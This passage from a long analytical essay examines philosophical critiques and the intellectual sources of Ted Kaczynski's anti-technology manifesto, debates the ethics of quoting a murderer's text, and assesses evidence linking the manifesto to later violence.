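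Kaczynski believed that if industrial society survived, it would end in extinction or in something like *Brave New World*. Moen objects that he gives no argument that these are the only possibilities, and that the forecast is hard to reconcile with his belief that societies are unpredictable. Bostrom and Savulescu think that technology could also give people longer, richer and safer lives. They recommend research on risks to humanity's survival, stronger institutions and more international cooperation. Savulescu also favours increased surveillance and "moral enhancement", the use of social and perhaps biological methods to make people more cooperative and empathetic. Kaczynski would have seen this as part of the catastrophe, since he feared a society that engineers people to fit its needs.

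Moen calls these recommendations far more promising than Kaczynski's, though he admits it is hard to estimate whether they would work. They face the obstacles he has just described. Governments that want a treaty on artificial intelligence have to overcome the arms race that makes the treaty necessary, and moral enhancement would be one more technology with unpredictable effects. But people can usually try again if negotiations fail, whereas an attempt to destroy industry everywhere could kill vast numbers of people even if it failed.

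### Whether philosophers had ignored Kaczynski

Moen wrote that Skrbina was the only academic philosopher who had discussed Kaczynski's ideas in any detail. This is fairly accurate if "academic philosopher" means someone who teaches in a philosophy department and "discussed" means in print. Peter Ludlow had attacked the manifesto's logic in 2013, but at a festival. Moen cites a 2017 *Bioethics* article by P. Torres, but it mentions Kaczynski only briefly.

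Scholars in neighbouring fields had written more than philosophers. Fleming lists articles by the political scientist Timothy Luke in 1996, by Bron Taylor, who studies religion and environmentalism, in 1998, and by Scott Corey in 2000. Corey's article ran to 25 pages in the journal *Telos*, and Kaczynski wrote comments on it in prison. These articles are consistent with Moen's statement about philosophers, but they weaken the broader claim in his abstract that nobody had subjected the ideas to careful philosophical criticism, unless one draws a sharp line between philosophy and political theory. Fleming agrees with Moen that there was little scholarly literature, and adds that none of it had used the archives.

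### Where the ideas came from

Fleming had earlier written about Thomas Hobbes and collective responsibility. His current project at the University of Nottingham, "Revenge of the Luddites", is about the ideas that motivate attacks on scientists and infrastructure. He published his first article on Kaczynski in 2021, when he was at Cambridge. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) reported that he traced the manifesto's ideas mainly to Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin Seligman. According to Encyc's *Theodore John Kaczynski*, the sources were Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1954), Morris's *The Human Zoo* (1969) and Seligman's *Helplessness* (1975).

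Kaczynski took from Ellul the idea that modern techniques form a single system, which develops without anyone controlling it. Other readers had already noticed Ellul's influence. Fleming traces the power process and surrogate activities to Morris and Seligman, which is more surprising because these concepts can easily seem to be Kaczynski's own inventions. Fleming also thinks Kaczynski probably borrowed "oversocialization" from the French biologist René Dubos.

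Morris compared people in cities to animals in a zoo. A captive animal gets its food without hunting and has to find something else to do, and Morris thought people who no longer struggle to survive also look for substitutes. This is very close to Kaczynski's account of Hirohito and his marine biology. In the 1960s, Seligman took part in experiments in which dogs received electric shocks they could not stop. Many of these dogs later failed to escape shocks even when they only had to jump over a low barrier. Seligman called this learned helplessness and proposed it as a model of human depression. Kaczynski likewise thought people become depressed and defeated when their own efforts do not get them what they need.

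Fleming had unusually good evidence for claims of this kind. The University of Michigan's Labadie Collection has copies of much of what the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin, including journals, notes and drafts, as well as his prison letters. Pennsylvania Western University has further papers from James Fitzgerald, a former FBI agent and forensic linguist who worked on the case, in a collection that opened only in 2021. Together, the papers directly document what Kaczynski read over more than 50 years. Kaczynski's comments on Corey's article, for instance, are part of Fleming's evidence that by the time he wrote the manifesto he had read Ellul on technology, propaganda and revolution but not on anarchism.

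Comparing the manifesto with Kaczynski's sources also supports Moen. Seligman's dogs suffered because they could not control the shocks, and his theory does not require the cause to be another person. Smallpox and drought are uncontrollable too, so if helplessness does the damage, Kaczynski should have counted them fully against life before industry. Morris thought the human zoo had great benefits, including medical care, as well as pressures. Kaczynski kept the point about boredom but gave very little credit to the benefits.

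Kaczynski could answer that hunter-gatherers had more control over the dangers they faced. He writes that a man threatened by a fierce animal can fight, and a hungry man can look for food. That may be true of predators and hunger, though not of most diseases, and the overall comparison depends on how often each danger arose, which Kaczynski does not try to estimate.

### Whether Kaczynski was an environmentalist

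Fleming's 2024 article in the *American Political Science Review* starts from a finding in research on political violence that environmental activists sabotage property but hardly ever kill people. A study of 11,562 illegal acts connected with the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010 found only four fatal attacks, three of them by Kaczynski. The fourth was the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal rights activist, who said he acted to protect Muslims. If Kaczynski was not an environmentalist either, the finding has almost no exceptions.

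Many people have assumed that Kaczynski was an environmentalist. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, called his worldview "anti-technology, pro-environment". Fleming thinks the label owes a lot to American politics in 1995. After an anti-government extremist bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City that April, people on the left blamed the Republican Party and the gun lobby. When the manifesto appeared in September, conservative commentators blamed environmentalists in return, and one of them compared the manifesto to a book by Vice President Al Gore.

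To test the label, Fleming compared how the ideologies' concepts fit together, since ideologies can share a word such as "freedom" and mean different things by it. He also traced where the concepts came from. This does not commit the genetic fallacy, because Fleming was classifying Kaczynski's ideas, not judging whether they were true. If Kaczynski closely resembled environmentalists and had learned from them, he would be a clear example of an environmentalist who killed. If he resembled them without having learned from them, he might count as an eccentric environmentalist. If he had learned from them but ended up with a different set of concepts, his ideology would be related to environmentalism rather than a form of it.

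Fleming found that one of Kaczynski's links to environmentalism, his interest in wild nature, was genuine. Sale and Alston Chase, Kaczynski's biographer, had suspected that the manifesto invoked wild nature only to attract supporters. But the idea appears in a letter that Kaczynski sent to the Wilderness Society in 1969, more than 25 years before the manifesto. In a 1979 essay, he cited the environmental historian Roderick Nash and defined wildness as "that which is not controlled by organized society".

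Otherwise the chronology counts against an environmentalist origin. Kaczynski first heard of Earth First!, the best-known radical environmental group of the time, in about 1987, when he had been sending bombs for almost ten years. He heard of Arne Naess, a founder of deep ecology, only after his arrest. He did read the movement's publications, and apparently used one of them to choose some of his targets. But he wrote an essay urging Earth First! to give at least half its journal to subjects such as genetic engineering, computers and propaganda. He wanted to turn environmentalists against technology, and he treated wilderness as a side issue.

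Kaczynski also saw nature differently from radical environmentalists, who tend to emphasise cooperation and balance. Many of them regard all life as sacred, which gives them a strong reason not to kill. Kaczynski emphasised competition and the struggle for survival, and wrote in a letter that a "significant amount of violence is a natural part of human life". Fleming thinks this view helped him justify his own violence. Any such justification is poor, because disease is also natural, and that doesn't justify spreading it.

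One passage of the manifesto supports Fleming's conclusion especially well. In it, Kaczynski concedes that people might one day solve their environmental problems through a rational, comprehensive plan. Someone who mainly wanted clean rivers and a stable climate would have welcomed that, but Kaczynski would still have wanted to destroy the system, because a carefully managed planet is not wild and the people on it are not free in his sense.

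The anarchist label fits no better. In 1995 Kaczynski told the New York Times that he had called himself an anarchist because he needed some label and no other seemed right. He does not appear to have read Proudhon, Bakunin or Kropotkin, and his thought has no place for equality, which is central to anarchism. By 2012 he considered the label "a big, big mistake".

The historian Peter Staudenmaier has instead connected Kaczynski with German conservatives who attacked industry in the early twentieth century, such as Oswald Spengler, though he admits there is little sign that Kaczynski knew their work. Fleming found no trace of them in the papers. Spengler feared that other races would use technology against white people, whereas Kaczynski mocked Americans who feared Japanese car sales. In a 2020 essay, Kaczynski called eco-fascism, which combines racism with the defence of nature, a branch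 of leftism. Eco-fascists have admired him anyway. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) reports that the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 had quoted him.

Fleming concludes that Kaczynski was an anti-technology terrorist and at most a "second or third cousin" of the environmentalists. The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Some of it comes from what Kaczynski said about his reading after his arrest, and he had an interest in seeming independent. Fleming acknowledges the problem and replies that nothing in the archives contradicts these statements. That is reassuring, but Kaczynski could have read library books without leaving a record.

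Whether Kaczynski's ideology counts as environmentalist also depends on the definition. Fleming provisionally applies the term to any ideology centrally concerned with ecology or nonhuman nature, and Kaczynski did make wild nature his ideal. But his letters show that he cared more about the wildness than the nature. In January 2004 he told Skrbina that people could experience wild nature better on abandoned land, even land ruined by mining, than in a national park. On wasteland a person could hunt, make a fire, build a shelter and "get off the leash", while a park has rules and rangers.

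The letter also helps show whether Kaczynski ultimately valued naturalness, struggle, freedom or fulfilment, which Moen could not tell. His preference for a ruined mine over a protected forest shows that he did not value untouched nature above everything else. He seems to have valued freedom most, and to have understood it as living by one's natural instincts without control by organised society. This makes his different treatment of disease and bureaucracy less arbitrary than Moen thought, because disease does not put people under anyone's control. The letter does not provide the argument Moen demanded, that this freedom is worth more than the lives a collapse would end.

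### The literature in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers of anti-technology movements have looked more at Kaczynski's followers and their allies. Mauro Lubrano's article *Stop the Machines* (2021) compared insurrectionary anarchists with radical environmentalists. He found that they tell different stories and have different goals but share an apocalyptic outlook, which he thought was making them more dangerous. He has since written a book on anti-technology extremism. *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025), Jacobin's review of the book, begins with a mail bomb that injured two scientists at a Mexican institute in August 2011.

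Lubrano groups together movements that Fleming separates. According to a summary by ICCT, eco-extremists want revenge on technology and have no hope of a better future, while eco-fascists think technology weakens the bond between a people and its land. Kaczynski, by contrast, hoped for a better future and rejected racial politics. The two approaches are compatible, since people can attack the same laboratories for different reasons. Lubrano's grouping is probably more useful for protecting laboratories, and Fleming's distinctions for answering the attackers' arguments.

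Philosophers have added less. Chad Haag published a favourable book, *The Philosophy of Ted Kaczynski*, in 2019. In one chapter of a philosophy master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Lagarde (2022) reads Kaczynski alongside Morris and Ellul, two of the three writers Fleming had identified.

The largest study is Fleming's *Anti-Tech* (2026), a 324-page book that Cornell University Press is due to publish in Britain on 15 December 2026. Fleming calls Kaczynski's ideology "bioprimitivism", a term he first suggested in his first article. The publisher describes Kaczynski as a rogue social scientist who combined psychology with the study of animal behaviour to attack the modern world from within a scientific worldview. It adds that he appeals to people because of this scientific manner.

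Kaczynski's scientific manner would help explain why technologists and technology writers such as Joy and Kelly took him seriously. They could follow numbered paragraphs about goals and effort more easily than Heidegger. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Morris and Seligman also wrote in a scientific manner and sold many books, yet they have not inspired bombings. Kaczynski's crimes must account for a good part of his following.

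In an essay from November 2026, Sagar also sees Kaczynski as a kind of rationalist. He therefore warns that something has gone badly wrong with any worldview "only a few premises away from that of the Unabomber". Moen's comparison of Kaczynski with Bostrom and Savulescu suggests that a worldview can be that close to Kaczynski's without having gone badly wrong. Bostrom and Savulescu accept that technology is hard to predict and that arms races make it hard to restrain, but they recommend research and treaties because they also value what technology has done for people. Kaczynski gave those benefits almost no weight, and that one premise is enough to separate his view from theirs.

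## Is it right to quote and debate a murderer's text?

Quoting the manifesto gives Kaczynski a little of what he killed for. In paragraph 96 he defends the murders as necessary to make a "lasting impression" on the public. The Washington Post gave him readers in 1995 but could not make them remember him. Kurzweil, Joy, Skrbina and Moen have all helped keep him in public memory by quoting or debating his text.

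Moen acknowledges at the start of *The Unabomber's Ethics* that nobody should want to make violence "an effective means to get ideas across". Critics also worry that discussing the manifesto wrongs the victims, makes Kaczynski look like a serious thinker and draws some readers towards violence.

### The reward for killing

The worry about rewarding Kaczynski is really about people who might copy him, since nothing written now can prevent the murders he has already committed. Arthur Sulzberger of the New York Times didn't consider imitators when he weighed publication in 1995. In the Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript*, he calls it "a pretty good deal" if printing the text stopped the killing, and says that otherwise the papers would have lost only the cost of the newsprint. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Unabomber's Manifesto*, critics of the decision thought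 it would also encourage imitators.

The historian Edward Tenner, in *Bloody-Minded Philosophers*, agreed that publishing the manifesto may have saved lives but thought it had set "a dangerous precedent". He was writing after a gunman tried to take hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters in Maryland. The example is weak because the gunman probably wanted attention but need not have learned from Kaczynski that terrorism attracts it. Tenner himself notes that the gunman, unlike Kaczynski, had protested openly before he turned to threats.

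Printing a text under threat is also different from discussing it later. A newspaper that gives in shows the next bomber that threats work. Moen wrote more than 20 years after the last bombing, when Kaczynski could no longer threaten anyone, and the prospect of an article in *Bioethics* would motivate few people to kill. Potential killers are more likely to notice the films and television series about him. *The Unabomber was a monster* (Tinline, 2026) lists a 2017 drama series, a four-part documentary, a 2021 film and a new Netflix film starring Russell Crowe.

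One philosopher's silence would therefore barely reduce the reward. But everyone who writes about the manifesto could say the same, just as every driver in Kaczynski's example can say that giving up his own car would change nothing. The defence works only if the discussion does enough good to outweigh its small share of the harm.

### Gelernter and the other victims

In June 1993, David Gelernter opened a parcel at Yale that looked like a student's dissertation. He lost his right thumb and little finger to the bomb inside, which also badly damaged his right eye and a lung, according to Attarian's (1998) review of Gelernter's 1997 memoir, *Drawing Life*.

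Gelernter's main complaint was that people had stopped making moral judgements. In a 1997 C-SPAN interview about his memoir, *Drawing Life*, he praised the FBI agents he had met because they saw criminals "as evil and not as curiosities". A news magazine had called the bomber a "Mad Genius" on its cover, and Gelernter guessed that people liked to call a criminal mad because it spared them from judging him. In a passage that Attarian quotes, Gelernter warned that people who are "too squeamish to call evil by its right name" lose their best protection against murderers.

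Gelernter put much of the blame on intellectuals, who he thought had made tolerance almost their only virtue. The Mises Review's *The Left's Favorite Killer* (1998) found the theory intriguing but asked whether Americans were really indifferent to terrorism. Most plainly were not, and prosecutors sought the death penalty for Kaczynski until he pleaded guilty. Kirkus Reviews' *Drawing Life* called Gelernter's book a "peculiar rant" and suspected that he had held nearly all its opinions for decades before the bomb. Perhaps he had, but that is no reason to reject them, just as the bombings are no reason to reject Kaczynski's opinions.

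Gelernter told C-SPAN that the bomber was "a legitimate topic of interest" for other people, though he himself felt "overwhelming revulsion" and could not keep his mind on the subject. Joy recorded in a footnote that Gelernter would have advised the newspapers not to print the manifesto, but the newspapers were facing a threat that later writers did not face.

His complaint does apply to anyone who treats the murders as a curious detail. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, *Every Last Tie by David Kaczynski* quotes Robert Wright's remark in Time that readers may not share the Unabomber's "approach to airing a grievance" but will find the grievance familiar. Wright was being ironic, but the phrase is still a very mild way to describe killing three people. Skrbina speaks of a "noble cause" in earnest, which is worse.

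A writer can avoid much of this by describing the crimes plainly, as Joy did when he called them murderous and named his injured friend. Some survivors and relatives may find even careful, respectful discussion painful, and Gelernter can't speak for all of them. He recalled in *Unresolved Evil* (Washington Examiner, 1998), an essay on the trial, that the bomber's targets had never held a group meeting, though most of the survivors gathered in an FBI witness room in Sacramento on the day the trial began.

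Gelernter recognised that publicity for a murderer can bring some benefit. In 2007, he told the Yale Daily News that he found the government's plan to auction Kaczynski's belongings "revolting, sickening, profoundly despicable", and he had predicted that the auction would be a publicity bonanza for Kaczynski. He remained opposed, but said he would love to see some of the victims get restitution. The victims had an obvious claim to that benefit, much stronger than the claim of people who want to read a lively book about the future of computing.

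### Kaczynski's standing

Calling Kaczynski a "Mad Genius" also makes a murderer sound important, and serious discussion of his ideas can do the same. In Stanford Magazine's *Beelzebub's SAT Scores*, a Harvard graduate suggests that most people were responding to Kaczynski's persona as a clever hermit rather than to his writing. After the arrest, the writer and other graduates played a game of counting the people in their dormitories who could have turned out to be the Unabomber.

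If intellectuals find Kaczynski interesting because he resembles them, they should be suspicious of their interest. Kurzweil probably wouldn't have quoted the same three paragraphs if a retired teacher had posted them on a website, because he would never have heard of them. Kaczynski himself argues in paragraph 96 that such writing would go unnoticed.

A critic can also lower Kaczynski's standing. Moen hoped to "demystify" him by showing where his philosophy fails. But critics can't control how others use their words. The publisher of *Technological Slavery* altered Joy's praise of a single passage so that it applied to Kaczynski's writing in general.

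### What the genetic fallacy settles

People who quote the manifesto often point out, correctly, that an argument is not bad just because a bad man made it. But this does not show that anyone should publicise Kaczynski's words, and Gelernter could accept the point without changing his mind.

Doctors have had a similar debate about citing the experiments in which Nazi doctors froze prisoners at Dachau. Even if the measurements were accurate, that alone would not justify citing them. Some researchers who wanted to use the data argued that nobody could ethically collect such data again. Kaczynski's readers can seldom make a similar argument, because most of his ideas are available elsewhere.

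In *One Lesson To Learn From Ted Kaczynski*, the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi quotes the biographer Alston Chase, who thought the public had ignored the manifesto because its ideas were so familiar. Ellul had argued that nobody controls technology as a whole. Ivan Illich argued in the 1970s that cars reshape cities until people can hardly manage without them. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), humanity depends on a machine that no one fully understands any more. Gelernter, whom Kaczynski tried to kill, was himself well known for his scepticism about computers, so a technologist looking for a critic could have quoted him.

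Quoting Kaczynski is sometimes justified. Moen and Fleming could hardly have studied him without quoting him, and Kelly thought Kaczynski put the case for technological autonomy more succinctly than other writers. Joy met the argument about dependence in Kaczynski's words and would have misled his readers by quietly replacing them with Ellul's.

The author's character also matters when readers have to take his word for something. Kelly, for example, was too quick to trust Kaczynski's story of why he turned to revenge. Readers can reasonably doubt a murderer's account of his own motives without committing the genetic fallacy.

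Sagar also avoids the fallacy. When he warns against any worldview only a few premises away from the Unabomber's, he is judging ideas by their implications rather than their origin. This can be sound, since if a set of premises really implies that people should post bombs to scientists, at least one of them must be false. But the argument does not identify the false premise, and counting premises is a poor way to measure danger. For example, a doctor who believes she should save as many lives as possible can justify murder by adding just one premise, that she may kill one patient to save five.

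Kaczynski's defence of the bombings, in paragraph 96, depends on the premise that it is acceptable to kill in order to be read. Kurzweil, Joy and Moen all reject that premise, so they can accept any of his others without accepting his defence of the bombings.

### Ignoring the text or answering it

Skrbina argued that ignoring Kaczynski's ideas would solve nothing. The problems of technology would remain, but people can work on them without discussing the manifesto, as most critics of technology do. Skrbina's argument works only against someone who uses the murders as an excuse not to discuss technology at all.

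Moen's justification is better because it concerns the text itself. He writes that it would perhaps have been best if Kaczynski's views were not widely known. Since they are, he thinks the worst situation is for them to be "never subject to careful criticism". Such criticism can give people reasons to reject the manifesto.

This assumes that a critic adds little to the manifesto's fame, which was probably true by the time Moen wrote. According to Crime Library's *Ted Kaczynski*, other newspapers had published the text, and Time Warner's website Pathfinder had advertised it as the first "epic-length attack on technology" to go out over a computer network. Sagar reports that the manifesto is still a bestseller on Amazon, with thousands of favourable reviews, and is free online in several languages. The assumption is weaker for Kurzweil and Joy. When they wrote, few people had read more than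 excerpts, and Wired must have shown the passage to many readers who would never have looked for it.

Moen's criticism also has to reach people who might otherwise admire Kaczynski. They may not read the bioethics journal that published it, but the article is also on the Anarchist Library, a website that hosts the manifesto.

Moen hopes philosophers can do more than protect a few readers. He thinks scrutinising terrorists' ideas can often discourage terrorism more effectively than condemnation or threats of retaliation, but that hardly anyone tries it. He offers no evidence that it works. People who join a violent group for company or status may not care that its arguments are poor, though Moen limits his claim to violence that is really ideological.

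Criticism also has to be accurate, because Kaczynski's admirers know the text. Al-Gharbi reads Kaczynski as saying that the system will inevitably destroy itself, and argues that the bombings were therefore pointless by Kaczynski's own theory. But Kaczynski writes in the manifesto that the system may survive, and that an earlier collapse would do less harm than a later one. An admirer who spotted the mistake might also dismiss al-Gharbi's better objection, that Kaczynski treats everyone as a pawn of "the System" and so explains very little about how anything happens.

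Moen's argument does not justify publishing Kaczynski without a reply. The Swiss publisher Xenia says in a disclaimer at the front of Kaczynski's *The Road to Revolution* that his crimes "cannot and will never be justified" and that a publisher should let readers judge. That is a reasonable defence of free speech. But the American edition that followed, *Technological Slavery*, left out Skrbina's letters, so its readers had to judge the exchange on reform without his side, which is fairly close to the situation Moen considers the worst.

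### Naming, paraphrasing and linking

Kurzweil and Joy named Kaczynski only after quoting him, which encouraged readers to judge the argument on its merits. It also kept readers from knowing whose words they were judging, and used a murderer's name as a surprise ending. Unlike Joy's friends, readers of Wired could not discuss the passage with Joy afterwards, and some of them confused his views with Kaczynski's.

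Kelly made his source clear by naming the Unabomber in his title, but many people reacted to the title without reading the essay. The Washington Post handled this better by opening its online copy of the manifesto, FC's *The Unabomber Trial* (1995), with a note about the murders and the threat to kill again. A writer who quotes a few paragraphs could include the same information in a sentence.

Paraphrasing Kaczynski gives him less of a platform because it does not spread his own phrases, but readers cannot easily tell whether the summary is fair. Virginia Postrel's summary of the passage on intelligent machines, for instance, was unfair. Omitting Kaczynski's name would deny him credit, but it would be plagiarism if the idea came from him.

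ICCT, a counter-terrorism centre in The Hague, takes more care than any of the technologists. Its 2022 study of Kaczynski's far-right admirers quotes both him and them, but does not link to primary sources "for ethical reasons". Readers can ask the authors for the material. Moen, by contrast, links to complete copies of the manifesto and *Anti-Tech Revolution*.

ICCT's caution makes sense for Telegram posts that call for attacks, which most readers would not otherwise see. It achieves much less for the manifesto, which anyone can find in seconds. A link also lets readers check quotations, which is useful because Kelly and Moen both joined sentences from different parts of the manifesto in misleading ways. Readers who have not seen the original also cannot notice the cuts in Joy's praise.

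### Whether engagement has led to violence

There is good evidence that violent people have read the manifesto and copied from it, but none of it links an attack to discussion of the text by technologists and philosophers.

The best-known recent reader is Luigi Mangione, who had two degrees in computer science. Sagar writes that Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, on 4 December 2024. In January 2024, Mangione had posted a review of Kaczynski's ideas on Goodreads. In his private journals, he criticised Kaczynski for killing indiscriminately, which would alienate "normies", and he favoured targeted assassinations.

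Sagar thinks we will probably never know how much Kaczynski directly influenced Mangione. The journals suggest that Mangione, too, thought people were badly adapted to modern technology. He could have taken this view from Kaczynski, or liked Kaczynski because he already held it. His declared enemy was the health insurance industry, not technology. Even if the manifesto influenced him, he could have bought it or read it free online without help from any philosopher.

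Mangione's case raises a problem for Moen's hope that criticism discourages terrorism. Mangione did criticize Kaczynski, but for his choice of victims. Criticism can prevent violence only if it weakens the belief that killing is justified.

Far-right attackers have used the manifesto too. According to ICCT, Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, plagiarised it, and the 2022 Buffalo supermarket attacker copied its criticisms of leftists. Kurzweil and Joy had quoted nothing from that part. Far-right groups on Telegram share reading lists that recommend Kaczynski, and the website of one movement, the Pine Tree Party, extensively catalogues his writings and prison letters. These groups have kept circulating the texts themselves even though Kaczynski called himself an "adversary" of eco-fascists.

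Skrbina is a harder case than Kurzweil or Joy because he did more than comment on an existing text. His questions led Kaczynski to write new arguments, which Skrbina helped publish. ICCT does not report that anyone acted on these arguments, but Skrbina did add to what extremists can read.

Some of Kaczynski's other intellectual contacts were closer to militant activists. Tinline mentions the anarchist John Zerzan, who praised his ideas, and Derrick Jensen, who corresponded with him and co-wrote *Deep Green Resistance* (2011), which called for dismantling industrial civilisation and led to an activist network. From the late 1990s, radical environmentalists in the western United States also committed arson to resist deforestation. They shared some of Kaczynski's aims, but this does not show that praise for him or correspondence with him caused any of the fires.

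The timing gives little reason to blame Kurzweil and Joy for the revival of interest in Kaczynski, because they quoted him about a decade before it began. Al-Gharbi dates the revival to the last years of Kaczynski's life, after the 2008 financial crisis and the later disputes over identity politics, when people began to talk of getting "Ted-pilled". The dates make *Technological Slavery* and the films more likely causes, though they may have followed the interest as much as created it.

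Research from 2025 and 2026 treats Kaczynski as important to anti-technology extremism. In *Stop the Machines*, Mauro Lubrano calls Kaczynski's thought a "beacon" for anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists who otherwise disagree. Lubrano also says the movement is still fringe, and warns that governments could confirm its story about an oppressive system if they overreact. Attempts to suppress the manifesto could have the same effect, by giving Kaczynski's admirers an example of the censorship they expect.

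The Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research group, is more worried about social media. Its *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) calls Kaczynski the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism. It cites a study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This does not show that the fear causes the support, and most people who tell a researcher that violence can be justified never commit any. People can also easily come to fear technology without reading Kaczynski or anyone who has quoted him.

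Technology enthusiasts may be adding to that fear. The experts in Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, think that talk of artificial intelligence as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. If they are right, Kurzweil may have done more harm by insisting that nobody will stop technology than by quoting Kaczynski. This is speculative, but people who think that a technology threatens them and that no law or vote could restrain it have one less good reason to protest peacefully.
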